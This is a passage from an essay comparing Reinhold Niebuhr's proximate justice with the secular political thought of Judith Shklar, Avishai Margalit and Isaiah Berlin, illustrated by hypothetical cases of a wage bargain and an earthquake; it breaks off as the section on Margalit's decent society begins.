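# The liberalism of fear, the decent society and value pluralism compared with Niebuhr's proximate justice

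## Niebuhr's proximate justice and what counts as a secular counterpart

Proximate justice is the partial, revisable justice that self-interested groups can reach. Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971), an American Protestant theologian and political writer, held that no other kind is possible in politics. He was arguing against the many liberals and Marxists of his day who hoped that the right institutions would one day end the conflict between private interest and the common good.

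Three secular thinkers had political aims about as modest as Niebuhr's. Judith Shklar (1928–1992), a political theorist at Harvard, argued in *Ordinary Vices* (1984) and her essay "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) that liberal government exists first of all to protect people from cruelty and the fear of it. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit (born 1939) called in *The Decent Society* (1996) for institutions that do not humiliate the people under their authority. Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a historian of ideas at Oxford, defended value pluralism in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) and the essays of *The Crooked Timber of Humanity* (1990). According to value pluralism, there are many genuine values and they can conflict, so no society can realize all of them together.

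Nazism and Stalinism influenced all four thinkers. Berlin saw the revolutions of 1917 as a child in Petrograd. Shklar's Jewish family fled Riga in 1939. Margalit, the youngest, grew up in Jerusalem in the years just after the Holocaust. Niebuhr came from a German-speaking family in the Midwest and kept in touch with German churches. McKeogh, in *Reinhold Niebuhr's Christian Realism/Christian Idealism*, records that Niebuhr was warning of the Hitler movement as early as 1931 and by 1934 expected a new European war within years.

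Niebuhr thought the two regimes had made different mistakes. He considered the Nazis cynics, who recognized no law above their own strength. He put the Marxists among the idealists, who recognize a higher law but are foolish about how far self-interest bends everyone, themselves included. (*Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist*, an essay on the site Law & Liberty, complains that this lets the communists off too easily, given how many people they killed.) He therefore had two errors to avoid, and much of his political thought shows how one leads to the other.

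### Aiming at the best society and avoiding the worst

A reformer who aims at an ideal society starts by describing it and judges each measure by whether it brings that society closer, while one who aims to avoid the worst starts from the conditions nobody should have to live under and asks whether the measure makes them rarer or less likely. The two will usually support the same measures, such as closing a secret prison.

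The two approaches diverge when pursuing the ideal requires serious harm. When the Soviet government forced peasants onto collective farms around 1930, a believer in the classless society could weigh the deportations and famine, as terrible but finite harms, against a benefit with no end date. Someone whose first aim is to prevent such harms cannot justify them this way. Pursuing an ideal also ends, at least in theory, once the ideal is achieved, whereas the work of preventing tyranny and terror never ends because they can always return.

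Niebuhr doesn't fit neatly on either side. He kept an ideal, the wholly self-giving love of the Gospels, which was more demanding than most utopians' ideals. But he denied that any government could build a society on it. For him, the ideal is a standard for judgment, while governments can aim only at a tolerable order that is open to criticism and that nobody mistakes for the ideal.

Niebuhr was less settled about this early on. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) he called the belief in perfect justice a "valuable illusion". He thought people who fight injustice need it, although it also breeds fanatics and must be controlled by reason. This position is awkward because reformers have to draw energy from a belief that Niebuhr has told them is false. He relies on the idea much less in his later books.

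### From anxiety to the balance of power

Niebuhr came to these questions through his work as a parish pastor. According to a 1986 review of Richard Fox's biography in The New York Review of Books, he took up a post with a Detroit congregation in 1915, attacked the Ford Motor Company's labour policies, and was a socialist by the time he left for Union Theological Seminary in New York in 1928. In 1932 he predicted that social change in America would be practically impossible without considerable violence, and a year later he called himself a "Marxian". The theology came afterwards, partly because his brother Richard, also a theologian, told him that even *Moral Man* was too romantic about human nature.

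He set out that theology in his Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh, which the Gifford Archives' *The Nature and Destiny of Man* dates to 1938–40, and published it under the same title in two volumes (1941–43). His argument starts from two facts about people, which Time's *Faith for a Lenten Age* quotes him stating: man is a child of nature, driven by its impulses and confined to a short life, and he is also a spirit who can stand outside nature, himself and even his own reason. Religion Online's *Existential Anthropology* divides this second capacity into levels, from making tools, through forming general concepts, to self-consciousness, in which a person looks at himself as if from outside. An animal can be hungry, but a person can also foresee being hungry in twenty years, foresee dying, and suspect that none of it will matter much to the universe.

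Religion Online's *Man the Sinner* states that Niebuhr regarded finitude and freedom together as a good condition, ordained by God, and located sin in the attempt to escape from it. But the condition makes people anxious, and he called anxiety "the internal precondition of sin". Anxiety is the occasion of sin but doesn't force anyone into it, because a person with perfect trust in God could in principle live with the insecurity. In practice nobody quite does, and people try to make themselves safe, usually at someone else's expense.

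Here Niebuhr resembles Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that mutual fear makes a strong state necessary. But McKeogh points out that Niebuhr's version is more pessimistic. Hobbes's sovereign can end the fear by disarming everyone else, whereas no sovereign can remove the insecurity Niebuhr describes, because it is spiritual as well as physical.

In the first chapter of *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, Niebuhr (1944) traced the desire for power to anxiety, rejecting the picture of man as an essentially harmless creature who wants only to survive. Because people can anticipate danger, they want a margin of power against it, and because they half-know their own insignificance, they want prestige to cover it. The will to live turns into a will to power, though it can also turn into a wish to give oneself to others. Niebuhr thought both developments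 equally human, which is why he was never simply a pessimist. One person's power and prestige always encroach on someone else's, so conflicts between people are seldom just about survival.

Reason cannot solve the problem, because the same process affects it. People see from one place and one time, and they find that hard to bear, so they claim to see more than they do. In a passage that Time quotes, Niebuhr described the resulting "ideological taint" in all human knowledge as partly an effort to hide ignorance "by pretension". This is central to his disagreement with those who expected education or social science to end social conflict, since an employer who learns more also becomes better at arguing for employers' interests. Niebuhr therefore considers pride the root vice, whereas Shklar would put cruelty first.

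*Moral Man and Immoral Society* is about groups. An individual may sometimes put another person's interest above his own, though Niebuhr thought even this rare and once told an interviewer that "only mothers, martyrs, mystics and monastics" manage self-sacrifice. Groups never do, partly because a group has no single conscience to notice its selfishness. Loyalty also feeds collective selfishness, since a soldier who unselfishly gives up everything for his country is serving its self-interest. Leaders, moreover, are trustees. A statesman who endangered his nation for a higher value would face a charge of treason, and Niebuhr thought that nations should not commit suicide anyway.

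So love cannot be the rule for dealings between groups, and justice has to be the rule instead. By justice Niebuhr meant weighing rights and competing claims, with some means of enforcing the result. He did not see justice as merely second best, because love without it can do damage even inside a family, where affection is often biased and a person needs some claim to rely on when it fails. But justice also depends on love. People weigh claims in their own favour, so justice that is only calculation gradually falls below even its own standard. A readiness to begin from the other side's rights corrects this.

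Love thus remains a standard that every political act fails. Niebuhr's hardest example was the saturation bombing of enemy cities in a just war, which he thought was necessary but still left the bombers guilty. He would say the standard can still tell one act from another, because some acts fall further short of it than others, and that politics is about this difference. This seems right, but he never offered a scale for measuring how far an act falls short, so that is left to judgment.

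Niebuhr thought that groups, each favoring its own interests, get as far as justice mostly because other groups resist them. The chief check on the power of a class or nation is the power of another, and gross injustice is avoidable only where the contending forces are roughly equal. But a balance of power is unstable by itself (the First World War broke out from one), so a society also needs a government that can hold the balance and settle disputes by law. That government is itself a concentration of power, run by people with interests, and is never quite impartial.

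Niebuhr's view of human nature led him to support democracy. In the foreword to his 1944 book, he observed that pessimists who want an all-powerful ruler to keep order are inconsistent, because they exempt the ruler from their pessimism. If people tend to treat others unjustly, power makes that tendency worse in anyone, including a king or a party secretary. Consistent optimism is also dangerous, because it leaves a free society unprepared for disorder, which makes tyranny more likely. Democracy suits people because they are just enough to reach what he called "tentative and tolerable adjustments", but someone must still be able to stop them when they act unjustly.

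Finally, Niebuhr argued that no settlement stays just, because the people and the balance of power behind it change. He developed this point most fully for property. Liberals believed that private property was mainly a defence for its owner and that the market would keep owners' power in balance. Marxists believed that common ownership would abolish economic power. Niebuhr argued that both overlooked that all property is power, and that this power does not vanish when ownership changes. Private ownership of a modern factory gives a few people control over many. Social ownership gives that control to managers and officials, as the rise of a managerial class in Soviet Russia had shown, and can put economic and political power in the same hands.

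Niebuhr thought the Marxist account of industrial property was closer to the truth than the liberal one, but he advised a community to "walk warily" and to test the effect of each experiment before trying the next. The chapter closes with his best-known political sentence, "democracy is a method of finding proximate solutions for insoluble problems." The problem of property is insoluble in the sense that no arrangement ends the quarrel over it, and a solution is proximate when it improves matters for now but leaves the quarrel open.

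### A wage settlement

In a hypothetical factory with a thousand workers, a worker who quits can earn $18 an hour elsewhere, and the owners would close the plant rather than pay more than $30. Both sides are better off at any wage between those figures than they would be if they parted. They therefore have $12 an hour to divide, and self-interest alone doesn't determine how they should divide it.

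Without a union, the owners deal with workers one at a time. Each worker needs the job more than the owners need that worker, and the wage settles at $19 an hour. Then the workers organize. A strike would now stop the whole plant, the owners have orders to fill, and after some weeks of bargaining the two sides sign a three-year contract at $25. At two thousand hours a year each, the extra $6 moves $12 million annually from the owners to the workers. The wage rose without anyone becoming a better person, because each side can now hurt the other.

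Both sides also argued from figures. The union cited rents and food prices, the company cited foreign competitors, and all of the figures may well have been accurate. Each side had collected the facts that helped it. Niebuhr would expect this, and he would not expect a neutral expert to fix it completely, since somebody has to choose the expert.

The government does not set the wage, but it has to make the company bargain, keep hired guards away from the picket line, and enforce the contract. Congress took on much of this in the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Legislators have their own obligations to employers and unions, so the government also needs oversight.

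A wage of $25 is clearly more just than $19, if the earlier wage reflected little except the workers' weakness, but it falls well short of the standard of love. Neither side began from the other's good, and neither could have done so wholeheartedly. A union delegate who gave up the raise out of affection for the owners would be betraying the members. People outside the room also bear some of the cost. Suppose that a contractor employs the night cleaners at $18 and that they have no part in the negotiations. A balance of power does not help people who bring no power to it. If some union members insist on raising the cleaners' case, even though this somewhat weakens their own claim, they are doing what Niebuhr had in mind when he wrote that justice needs love to keep it from sinking.

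The $25 figure will not last. If prices rise by a fifth over the life of the contract, $25 at the end buys what about $20.80 bought at the start, and most of the gain is lost even though everyone has kept their word. Or the union may grow strong enough to shut out newcomers and become the party that needs checking. In either case the two sides will have to renegotiate, and later do so again.

### Where Niebuhr put the limit

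Niebuhr settles for proximate justice because he thinks the limit lies in human beings, rather than in scarcity, bad laws or the ignorance of a particular period, all of which people might overcome. Providence's *Reinhold Niebuhr and the First Image* (2021) describes the condition as perennial and universal, with "no elite of elect souls" who could rescue everyone else. Many people have held a low opinion of human nature while excepting their own party or class, and that exception licenses unchecked power. Niebuhr also asked those who blamed institutions how essentially good people had come to produce corrupt ones.

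In its strong form, Niebuhr's premise is that every human achievement, on any level and by anyone, contains some corruption of self-love. He thought that every page of history confirmed this, but it is hard to test because a determined observer can find self-interest in anything. His claim that nations never act beyond their interest has the same problem. He praised the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe after 1945, as "wise self-interest", and contrasted it with the narrow and self-defeating self-interest of the American insistence on debt repayment after 1918. But if a nation's true interest can include the recovery of its former enemy, the claim risks becoming true by definition. Britain's long and costly naval campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the kind of case that ought to be able to refute it, but it isn't obvious what Niebuhr would have accepted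 as a refutation.

Niebuhr's politics, however, needs only the weaker claim that people with unchecked power will abuse it often enough, and that nobody can reliably pick out the exceptions in advance. Twentieth-century history supports this claim well, and one can accept it without a doctrine of the Fall.

Rice (2008), in *Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau*, recalls that the philosopher Morton White coined the phrase "atheists for Niebuhr", with some derision, for the secular intellectuals who gathered round Niebuhr, among them the historians Arthur Schlesinger Jr. and Perry Miller and the philosopher Sidney Hook. Rice also cites the political scientist Michael Smith, who argued that Niebuhr's account of human nature depends on faith, so that Niebuhr can only tell a sceptic who questions its first assertions that they are mysteries beyond reason. This objection makes a secular version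 of Niebuhr's view worth looking for, because a government has to justify itself to sceptics as well as believers.

### Three tests of a counterpart

A secular position should count as a counterpart to proximate justice only if it limits what politics aims at, gives a reason for that limit, and leaves room for improvement within it.

Marxism fails the first test, and so does any liberalism that expects education and trade to end serious conflict eventually. The second test excludes people who settle for less only because they are tired or for tactical reasons. A politician who compromises only because the votes are missing has no view about the limits of politics, and will demand the full measure once the votes are there. The reason for accepting limits need not be Niebuhr's. Berlin, for instance, found the limit in values themselves, so that even people without pride would have to give up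 some goods to have others.

Realists tend to fail the third test. Hobbes severely limits the aims of politics and explains why, but once the sovereign has established peace, his subjects have little standing to ask for anything better. Niebuhr criticized him for this, arguing that his fear of anarchy had blinded him to tyranny. A milder case is George Kennan, the American diplomat who wanted foreign policy to follow the national interest because he thought nations knew too little to pursue anything grander. Niebuhr liked Kennan's modesty but thought that egotism was no cure for pretension, and that a country that looked only to its own interest would soon become cynical about the interests of others. Niebuhr believed there was no fixed limit to how just a society could become, although no society would ever be perfectly just.

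Hans Morgenthau, the German-born theorist of international politics and a close friend of Niebuhr's, is a useful test case. According to Rice, he said that he and Niebuhr had "come out pretty much the same on politics", and that he had not needed the "metaphysical" part to get there. Both remarks come from the church historian Martin Marty, who was recalling a faculty-club conversation from when he was a young professor, so the wording may not be exact. Niebuhr described their differences in 1967 as peripheral. Morgenthau clearly passes the first two tests, since he expected no end to power politics and traced it to a lust for power in human beings. Whether he passes the third is less clear. Rice locates the difference between the two men in Niebuhr's pairing of love with justice, and without some such standard above the balance of power, it is hard to say what would make one stable balance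 better than another.

Morgenthau's example shows that Niebuhr's friends, at least, could accept his politics without his theology. But Morgenthau mainly wrote about relations between states. Shklar, Margalit and Berlin wrote about what a society may do to the people inside it, which includes the cases of the wage settlement and the cleaners. Each of them supplied some kind of standard for judging it.

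## Shklar's liberalism of fear

Shklar judged societies by a ranking of evils, with cruelty as the worst. She first explained the ranking in a 1981 lecture at Columbia University. In the published version, *Putting Cruelty First* (1982), she recalled a Catholic friend who once asked her, with some irritation, why liberals have to reduce everything to cruelty. He was a gentle man who supported political freedom and thought cruelty a dreadful vice. He objected only to treating it as the *summum malum*, the greatest evil.

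Shklar thought that ranking cruelty as the worst vice conflicts with Christian faith. For Christians, a sin is an offence against God, so the worst sin has to be pride, which rejects God and gives rise to all the others. Niebuhr also considered pride the root vice. Cruelty is a wrong that one creature does to another, and people who put it first condemn it for what it does to the victim, so they cannot accept any higher purpose as an excuse, including a divine one. In Shklar's view, a believer can hate cruelty as intensely as anyone but cannot put it first. A Christian might answer that God never asks for cruelty, so the two rankings never conflict in practice. Shklar doubted this because Christians had tortured and burned heretics in defence of God's honour, and believers had generally been about as brutal as everyone else.

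The rankings also lead to different verdicts on particular acts. In Montesquieu's novel *Persian Letters*, Roxane, a wife in the harem of the tyrant Uzbek, kills herself in defiance of him. Someone who ranks pride first may see this as a sin, whereas Shklar saw courage. She thought pride suited victims. In her ranking, heresy and sexual offences move down because they need not hurt anybody, and the torture courts used to punish them becomes the greater wrong. Hypocrisy moves up because it makes cruelty easier. Shklar's example was the Spanish conquerors of the Americas, who told themselves the people they were killing were not fully human.

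In 1982 Shklar defined cruelty as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. Her 1989 essay *The Liberalism of Fear* widened the definition to physical, and secondarily emotional, pain that stronger people deliberately inflict on a weaker person or group to achieve some end, tangible or intangible. Under the later definition, a police officer who beats a suspect is cruel even if he wants only a confession and doesn't care whether the suspect is frightened.

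The wider definition also covers things that few people would call cruel. Hall (2023), in *Complacent and Conservative?*, points out that much public health policy involves physical pain for a political end and military training involves emotional pain. It is also unclear whether an official who tries to hurt a prisoner and fails has been cruel. Hall doesn't think this matters much, because Shklar wanted to direct attention to certain facts, and because no definition could list the new forms of cruelty that will appear. That seems fair for a political essay, but a legislature writing the prohibition into law would have to settle the cases she left open.

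### What hating cruelty can do to people

Shklar's two models, Michel de Montaigne and Montesquieu, had both served as magistrates in Bordeaux. Montaigne, the sixteenth-century essayist, lived through the French wars of religion and was revolted by the sight of cruelty. Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century theorist of law and government, was in her account Montaigne's disciple. She admired both but used them to show that putting cruelty first is risky for the people who do it.

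The main risk of considering cruelty the worst thing people do is misanthropy. Cruelty is common, so anyone who holds this view and pays attention will often be outraged, and may come to despise people in general. In one essay Montaigne decided that nobody could despise mankind more than it deserves, and he looked to animals for examples of good conduct. Shklar remarked that loathing one's own kind is hardly a cure for cruelty. It may even lead to more cruelty, since people find it easier to hurt those they already despise.

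One way to escape misanthropy is to admire victims. Montaigne overrated peasants and animals, Montesquieu overrated the Jews, at least when it helped his argument, and Dickens idolized children. Shklar understood the appeal, because praising victims shames the people who hurt them and gives the misanthrope someone to like. But most victims are just unlucky, and being a victim does not make anyone virtuous. Niebuhr similarly criticized people who think poorly of human nature but exempt one class.

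Shklar wrote in *Ordinary Vices* that those who hate cruelty may resort to moral cruelty themselves. Moral cruelty is deliberate and persistent humiliation, which can leave victims unable to trust themselves or anyone else even if nobody touches them. Shame is an obvious weapon against cruel people, and those who use it can become morally cruel without noticing. Suppose a town learns that a retired prison guard used to beat inmates. A trial and a sentence would be ordinary punishment. If his neighbours instead spend years making him repeat what he did in front of his grandchildren, Shklar's 1989 definition of cruelty covers them as well as him, because they are deliberately hurting someone weaker than they are for an end of their own.

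Hating cruelty does not necessarily make someone a liberal. Montaigne, who hated cruelty, thought most laws useless and most reforms likely to make things worse. As mayor of Bordeaux he did as little as possible because he thought this did the least harm. Shklar called his attitude "the conservatism of universal disgust", but doubted that it was really conservatism.

Montesquieu thought that individual characters hardly change, but that better laws can improve collective life anyway. He considered the English awful people with an excellent constitution. Reformers therefore did not need a moral revolution, which he thought impossible and tyrannical to attempt. Shklar adopted this view. In *Ordinary Vices* she wrote that liberal government for bad characters never promised that freedom would make people good. It promised only to remove the most horrible obstacles to any ethical effort they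 might choose to make.

### The weak and the powerful

In her 1989 essay, Shklar named "the weak and the powerful" as the basic units of political life. Other theorists had started from people who reason together, friends and enemies, patriotic citizen-soldiers, or energetic litigants, all of whom have some means of acting for themselves. Shklar wanted a theory of politics that starts with someone like a man alone in a police cell at night, who often cannot persuade, fight or sue his guards before morning.

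Shklar's argument starts from the fact that no government can protect people from one another without police, soldiers and prisons. Whoever commands these is stronger than the people they are supposed to protect. A constitution can settle who commands them and for how long, but it cannot make the prisoner as strong as the guard. Kaufmann (2020) observes in *Conflict in Political Liberalism* that the power that solves the problem of disorder can itself become a problem.

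Some of the people who hold this power will abuse it. Shklar thought that differences in power make public cruelty possible, and that it is almost always built into the system of coercion on which governments, liberal as well as tyrannical, depend. She did not mean that officials are worse than other people, or that a few sadists cause most of the trouble.

Official abuse on a large enough scale takes freedom away even from people who were not abused themselves. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, the police seize twenty people a year without charge and send them home injured. The average resident's chance of being seized is only one in five hundred a year. But nobody knows what drew the police to those twenty, so the others stop going to meetings, signing petitions and suing the mayor's brother, although the law still permits all of this. Shklar thought that liberalism aims to let every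 adult make as many effective decisions "without fear or favor" as is compatible with the same freedom for every other adult. The 9,980 adults whom the police left alone that year have lost much of that freedom.

For this reason she counted the fear of fear, along with cruelty, as part of the greatest evil. The fear she wanted to prevent comes from force that is "arbitrary, unexpected, unnecessary, and unlicensed". She did not want to abolish all fear, because alarm keeps animals and people out of danger and every legal system relies on some fear of punishment. If the police in the hypothetical town had to obtain warrants under published laws and could use no more force than an arrest required, they might still arrest twenty people a year. But the other residents would know what leads to an arrest and what happens afterwards, and most could go back to their meetings.

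The rule of law was therefore, for Shklar, the main instrument for restraining governments. But somebody has to enforce the law against the police, so she also wanted political power to be continually divided and subdivided. The institutions she considered necessary included representative democracy, an independent judiciary open to appeals, and many active associations able to check both officials and other powerful bodies. With these in place, the family of an injured man in the town can bring a case before a judge whom the police chief cannot dismiss, a lawyers' association can pay for it, and voters can remove the mayor who did nothing. Shklar described liberalism as permanently married to democracy, though in "a marriage of convenience". Liberalism benefits because citizens of a democracy can criticize officials in public.

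Rights serve the same purpose. In John Locke's tradition, people have rights by nature or from God, and Shklar thought this tradition imagined a society of sturdy citizens ready to defend those rights. According to Hall, she regarded rights as legal creations that had proved their worth by shielding the weak from the worst public cruelty. On this view, a right is something a person can use when threatened. For example, the right to see a lawyer within a day helps even a prisoner who can't stand up for himself, as long as the lawyer is willing to do it for him.

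Shklar was cautious about equality for similar reasons. Montaigne and Montesquieu feared what great inequality does to people, especially how power dazzles both those who have it and those who do not, but they did not value social equality in itself. Shklar called this position negative egalitarianism and thought it followed from putting cruelty first. Montesquieu did prize one strongly egalitarian institution, the jury chosen by lot, because jurors decide what happens to ordinary people charged with crimes.

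Shklar settled for less than a perfect society because power is unequal. A government strong enough to protect people is strong enough to terrorize them, and no reform can change that, so restraining it is a permanent task. Niebuhr favoured similar restraints, but he derived them from the anxiety and pride of every human being. Shklar needs only the weaker claim that some people with power will misuse it and nobody can reliably tell in advance who. That claim would also have been enough for Niebuhr's politics. It is still a claim about people, because a powerful government would frighten nobody if every official were reliably kind and everyone knew it.

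Shklar allowed one exception to the rule against cruelty, when some cruelty is necessary to prevent greater cruelties. This exception shows that she wanted governments to reduce cruelty overall, not merely to avoid committing it themselves. Governments could abuse the exception in the way she feared, and critics such as the philosopher John Kekes have also questioned her ranking of cruelty as the worst vice.

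### Which fears count

People fear many things besides the police, and liberals disagree about how many of these fears liberalism should address. The historian Alan Kahan, in *Freedom from Fear: An Incomplete History of Liberalism* (2023), retold the history of liberalism as a series of responses to religious fanaticism, revolution and reaction, poverty, totalitarianism and populism. According to a review of the book, Kahan's second wave of liberalism began after John Stuart Mill died in 1873, when poverty became the chief worry and split liberals into two camps. Classical liberals turned against the state as it sought more powers, while modern liberals wanted the state to fight poverty, which they thought threatened personal freedom.

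*A Symposium on Alan Kahan's Freedom From Fear* (Englert, Yack and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *The Review of Politics*. The contribution most relevant to Shklar is Bernard Yack's *What do Liberals Fear?* (2025). Yack agreed with Kahan that the fear of cruelty is too narrow to support a full history of liberalism, but objected to widening it by simply adding more fears to a list. Liberals would then seem to want a world with nothing to fear, which Nietzsche had already mocked as the timid wish of a herd. Yack proposed that the fears that make someone a liberal are about the power people exercise over one another. These include fears of fanaticism, totalitarianism and populism, because each extends that power.

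Yack thought poverty fits badly into the liberalism of fear, because a poor person fears being unable to meet natural needs, and that can happen without anyone else giving orders. He agreed that poverty can undermine freedom and that liberals have good reasons to reduce it, some of them distinctly liberal. But he did not think the fear of poverty was itself distinctly liberal, and he warned against making the end of poverty a government's main source of legitimacy, as the Soviet Union had done.

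Shklar's own answer falls somewhere between the two. In a little-known 1991 lecture, "Rights in the Liberal Tradition", she asked for freedom from intimidation by "either public or private agents". She objected to any concentration of social power that makes people afraid of losing employment, health or education, and said that liberals of fear favour reducing every form of social inequality. She did not demand complete material equality, and she still regarded systematic public cruelty as the greatest political evil. Hall uses the lecture to defend her against Samuel Moyn and other critics who find her liberalism complacent.

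On this view, fear of poverty counts when somebody can exploit it. Suppose a drought costs one farm worker his income for the year, while another worker's landlord threatens to dismiss and evict him if he testifies about a violent foreman. Both are afraid of going hungry, but only the second has to do what someone else wants. Yack's distinction clearly separates these two cases, but it is harder to maintain in practice because hungry people are easy to intimidate. When the first worker looks for another job, whoever hires him will have much the same power over him as the landlord has over the second worker.

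A government that waited for an actual threat would often act too late. So someone who accepts Shklar's argument has a strong reason to support unemployment insurance and public health care, because they protect people from those who could exploit their need. But this reason does not obviously extend to a poor, cold old woman from whom nobody wants anything. She has a better claim to help under Shklar's account of injustice.

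### An earthquake in two towns

Shklar begins *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) by asking when a disaster is a misfortune and when it is an injustice. The usual answer is that nature causes misfortunes, which people have to bear, while injustices are caused by someone who meant harm and can rightly be blamed. Shklar thought this distinction meant little in practice, because what people consider unavoidable often depends on technology, ideology and interpretation. Death from an infection was a misfortune before there was a cure, but it can be an injustice if someone withholds the cure.

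Suppose an earthquake strikes two neighbouring towns of the same size. For fifteen years both have had the same building code, which requires enough steel in concrete columns to stop them from snapping. Inspectors in the first town enforced the code, and 12 people die. In the second, 400 people die, nearly all in apartment blocks with half the required steel. The builder wanted to save money, and the inspector signed the forms without visiting the sites. Nobody caused the earthquake, but about 388 of the deaths in the second town were avoidable. Before engineers knew how to design such columns, the same collapses would have been a misfortune.

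The builder and the inspector acted unjustly in the ordinary sense. Shklar was also interested in passive injustice, the failure of citizens to stop wrongs that they could have stopped. Examples would include the workers who noticed how thin the steel was and said nothing, the lawyer who settled a tenant's complaint about cracks on condition that the tenant kept quiet, and the voters who knew that the council had cut the number of inspectors from six to two and did not mind. According to the site City Ethics, Shklar tied the idea to citizenship in a constitutional democracy and thought lawyers were especially prone to passive injustice. The link to democracy makes sense, since workers under a dictatorship might have had good reason to keep quiet.

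Shklar also gave weight to the sense of injustice, the anger people feel when they do not get what they believe they are due, especially when others led them to expect it. Because of the code, the tenants in the second town had expected their homes to be safe. After the collapse, the mayor may sincerely call it an act of nature while the survivors call it murder. Shklar thought that people in such different positions would not see even the facts in the same way. She therefore advised asking "the likeliest victims, the least powerful persons" which cruelties a society tolerates. In Niebuhr's terms, this would help those whom a balance of power leaves out. In the wage settlement described earlier, someone following her advice would first ask the night cleaners, who had no part in the bargaining.

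But victims can be mistaken. Kaufmann mentions people who suffer an injustice without recognizing it, as many women did before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, and people who believe without good reason that they have been wronged. After the earthquake, one survivor may blame the builder even though her building met the code, while another blames fate even though his did not. The town has to listen to both, and then it needs engineers and a court to determine whether either is right. Shklar likewise did not suggest that every complaint was sound, and she left the final assessment to democratic institutions.

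Shklar's view of misfortune also makes her modest aim more demanding over time. As people learn to prevent more kinds of suffering, they become responsible for more of it, so her politics, unlike Hobbes's, leaves much room for society to improve.

But nobody in the second town meant to hurt anyone, so by Shklar's definition the collapse involved greed, laziness and silence but no cruelty. The case therefore supports Douglass (2023), who denies in *Cruelty, Injustice, and the Liberalism of Fear* that her account of injustice is an application of the liberalism of fear. Other scholars, including John Dunn and Giunia Gatta, have treated her last two books as following from the liberalism of fear. Douglass notes that Shklar never mentions it or putting cruelty first in her work on injustice. He finds in *The Faces of Injustice* a separate, republican-inspired strand of her thought, in which citizens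 must do more than support constitutional government.

Douglass also argues that the two strands can conflict. Those who care too much about the duties of democratic citizens may come to consider injustice worse than cruelty, which could make cruelty easier and weaken liberal democracy. In the second town, the survivors are rightly angry. If they consider injustice the worst evil, they may think it reasonable to beat the inspector until he names everyone who took bribes, and to punish harshly all who kept quiet. Someone who puts cruelty first has to protect the inspector from the survivors, even while prosecuting him.

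If Douglass is right, Shklar had two standards and never said in *The Faces of Injustice* how to choose between them. But in her lecture on rights a year later, she again named systematic cruelty by governments as the great evil to avoid. This suggests that she had not changed her mind about the ranking and would have protected the inspector.

### Whether unequal power can supply the standard

Kaufmann sees a closer connection between fear and injustice, and defends Shklar as an answer to two groups of John Rawls's critics. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls derived principles for a just society from an imagined agreement among free and rational people. Realists such as Bernard Williams objected that this turns politics into applied moral philosophy. In Williams's view, people can oppose a policy because their interests are at stake, without making any error in reasoning, so philosophers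 cannot expect to end political conflict by argument. Non-ideal theorists such as Charles Mills objected that a model of a perfectly just society leaves out racism, sexism and class, which a theory of justice most needs to explain.

Kaufmann thinks that both groups identified real gaps but lacked a standard of their own. Williams required every state to justify itself to the people it coerces, which looks like a moral demand he had not defended. Mills still needed something like Rawls's principles to say what the injustices depart from. Shklar's standard is to avoid cruelty and the fear of it. She takes conflict between the weak and the powerful for granted, and people can see what is wrong with a secret prison without a description of the ideal society.

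The political theorist Corey Robin accused Shklar of deriving a moral rule from the bare fact that people fear pain. Kaufmann answers him with Hannes Bajohr's distinction between the fear of physical pain, which is the same everywhere, and the fear of fear, which can have different objects in different times and places. The rule against making people live in fear can therefore be universal even though what frightens them varies, and it covers more than a physical reflex.

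Kaufmann also claims that Shklar's standard comes from the structure of politics and depends on no moral theory. This seems too strong. Unequal power explains how officials can be cruel, but it does not show that cruelty is worse than disorder, poverty or impiety. A prince who learned from Machiavelli could accept everything Shklar wrote about the weak and the powerful and still side with the powerful.

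Shklar described putting cruelty first as a moral intuition based on ample observation, but she denied that people's nearly universal fear of cruelty is enough to justify this priority. She argued that liberals must also show that a universal ban on cruelty is a necessary condition of human dignity. Her test was whether the ban would help the vast majority meet their known needs and wants, and she thought both Kantians and utilitarians could accept this test. Her argument therefore depends on morality but not on any one moral theory.

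Kaufmann concedes two points to the critics. One, from the political theorist Matt Sleat, is that people disagree about the greatest evil just as they disagree about the greatest good, so Shklar assumes a consensus much as Rawls did. Shklar's Catholic friend, for example, refused to put cruelty first. But he also defended political freedom, and people who rank the vices differently can still agree to ban torture.

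The other concession is that Shklar idealized democratic institutions when she relied on them to hear complaints impartially. This concession is more damaging because, on her own account, the weak depend most on those institutions, which the powerful usually run. In the second town, the council that cut the number of inspectors might well choose the members of the inquiry.

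## Margalit's decent society

Shklar put physical cruelty first and emotional cruelty second. Margalit's *The Decent Society* is mostly about emotional cruelty, especially the kind public institutions inflict. In *Politik der Würde*, the German edition, Margalit (1996) traces the book to a conversation in an airport about twenty years earlier. He and the American philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser were discussing Rawls's theory of justice, which had impressed them both, when Morgenbesser declared that the urgent problem was the decent society, not the just society. Margalit admitted that he never quite found out what Morgenbesser meant. Years of talking with Palestinians in the occupied territories, and with immigrants to Israel from the former communist countries, persuaded him that a decent society ought to have something to do with humiliation.

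Margalit distinguished a decent society, whose institutions do not humiliate the people under their authority, from a civilized one, whose members do not humiliate one another. He thought communist Czechoslovakia could be called civilized but not decent, and that one could imagine a Czech Republic that was decent but less civilized. The people under an institution's authority include foreigners and prisoners, so a state that respects its citizens but treats its migrant labourers like cattle is not decent.

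Institutions can humiliate through their rules, as under the Nuremberg Laws and apartheid, or through what their staff do, as when Los Angeles police officers beat the black motorist Rodney King in 1991. Margalit was more interested in the staff's conduct than in the rules. He also focused on states, because a state claims a monopoly on force and so has an unusual power to humiliate.

The political theorist Steven Lukes doubted that institutions can be separated from individuals in this way. In *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* (1997), he pointed out that Jews in prewar Austria or Poland met antisemitism in many forms and would hardly have been comforted to hear that much of it was only private opinion. In George Orwell's novel *Burmese Days*, the Europeans' club keeps out non-whites, but this rule is more a result of the Europeans' racism than a cause of it. Lukes is probably right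 about causes, but the distinction still helps in deciding who has to act. A parliament can repeal a humiliating law in a month, whereas making neighbours polite would require police to monitor their conversations, which Shklar would have feared more than the rudeness.

### A sound reason

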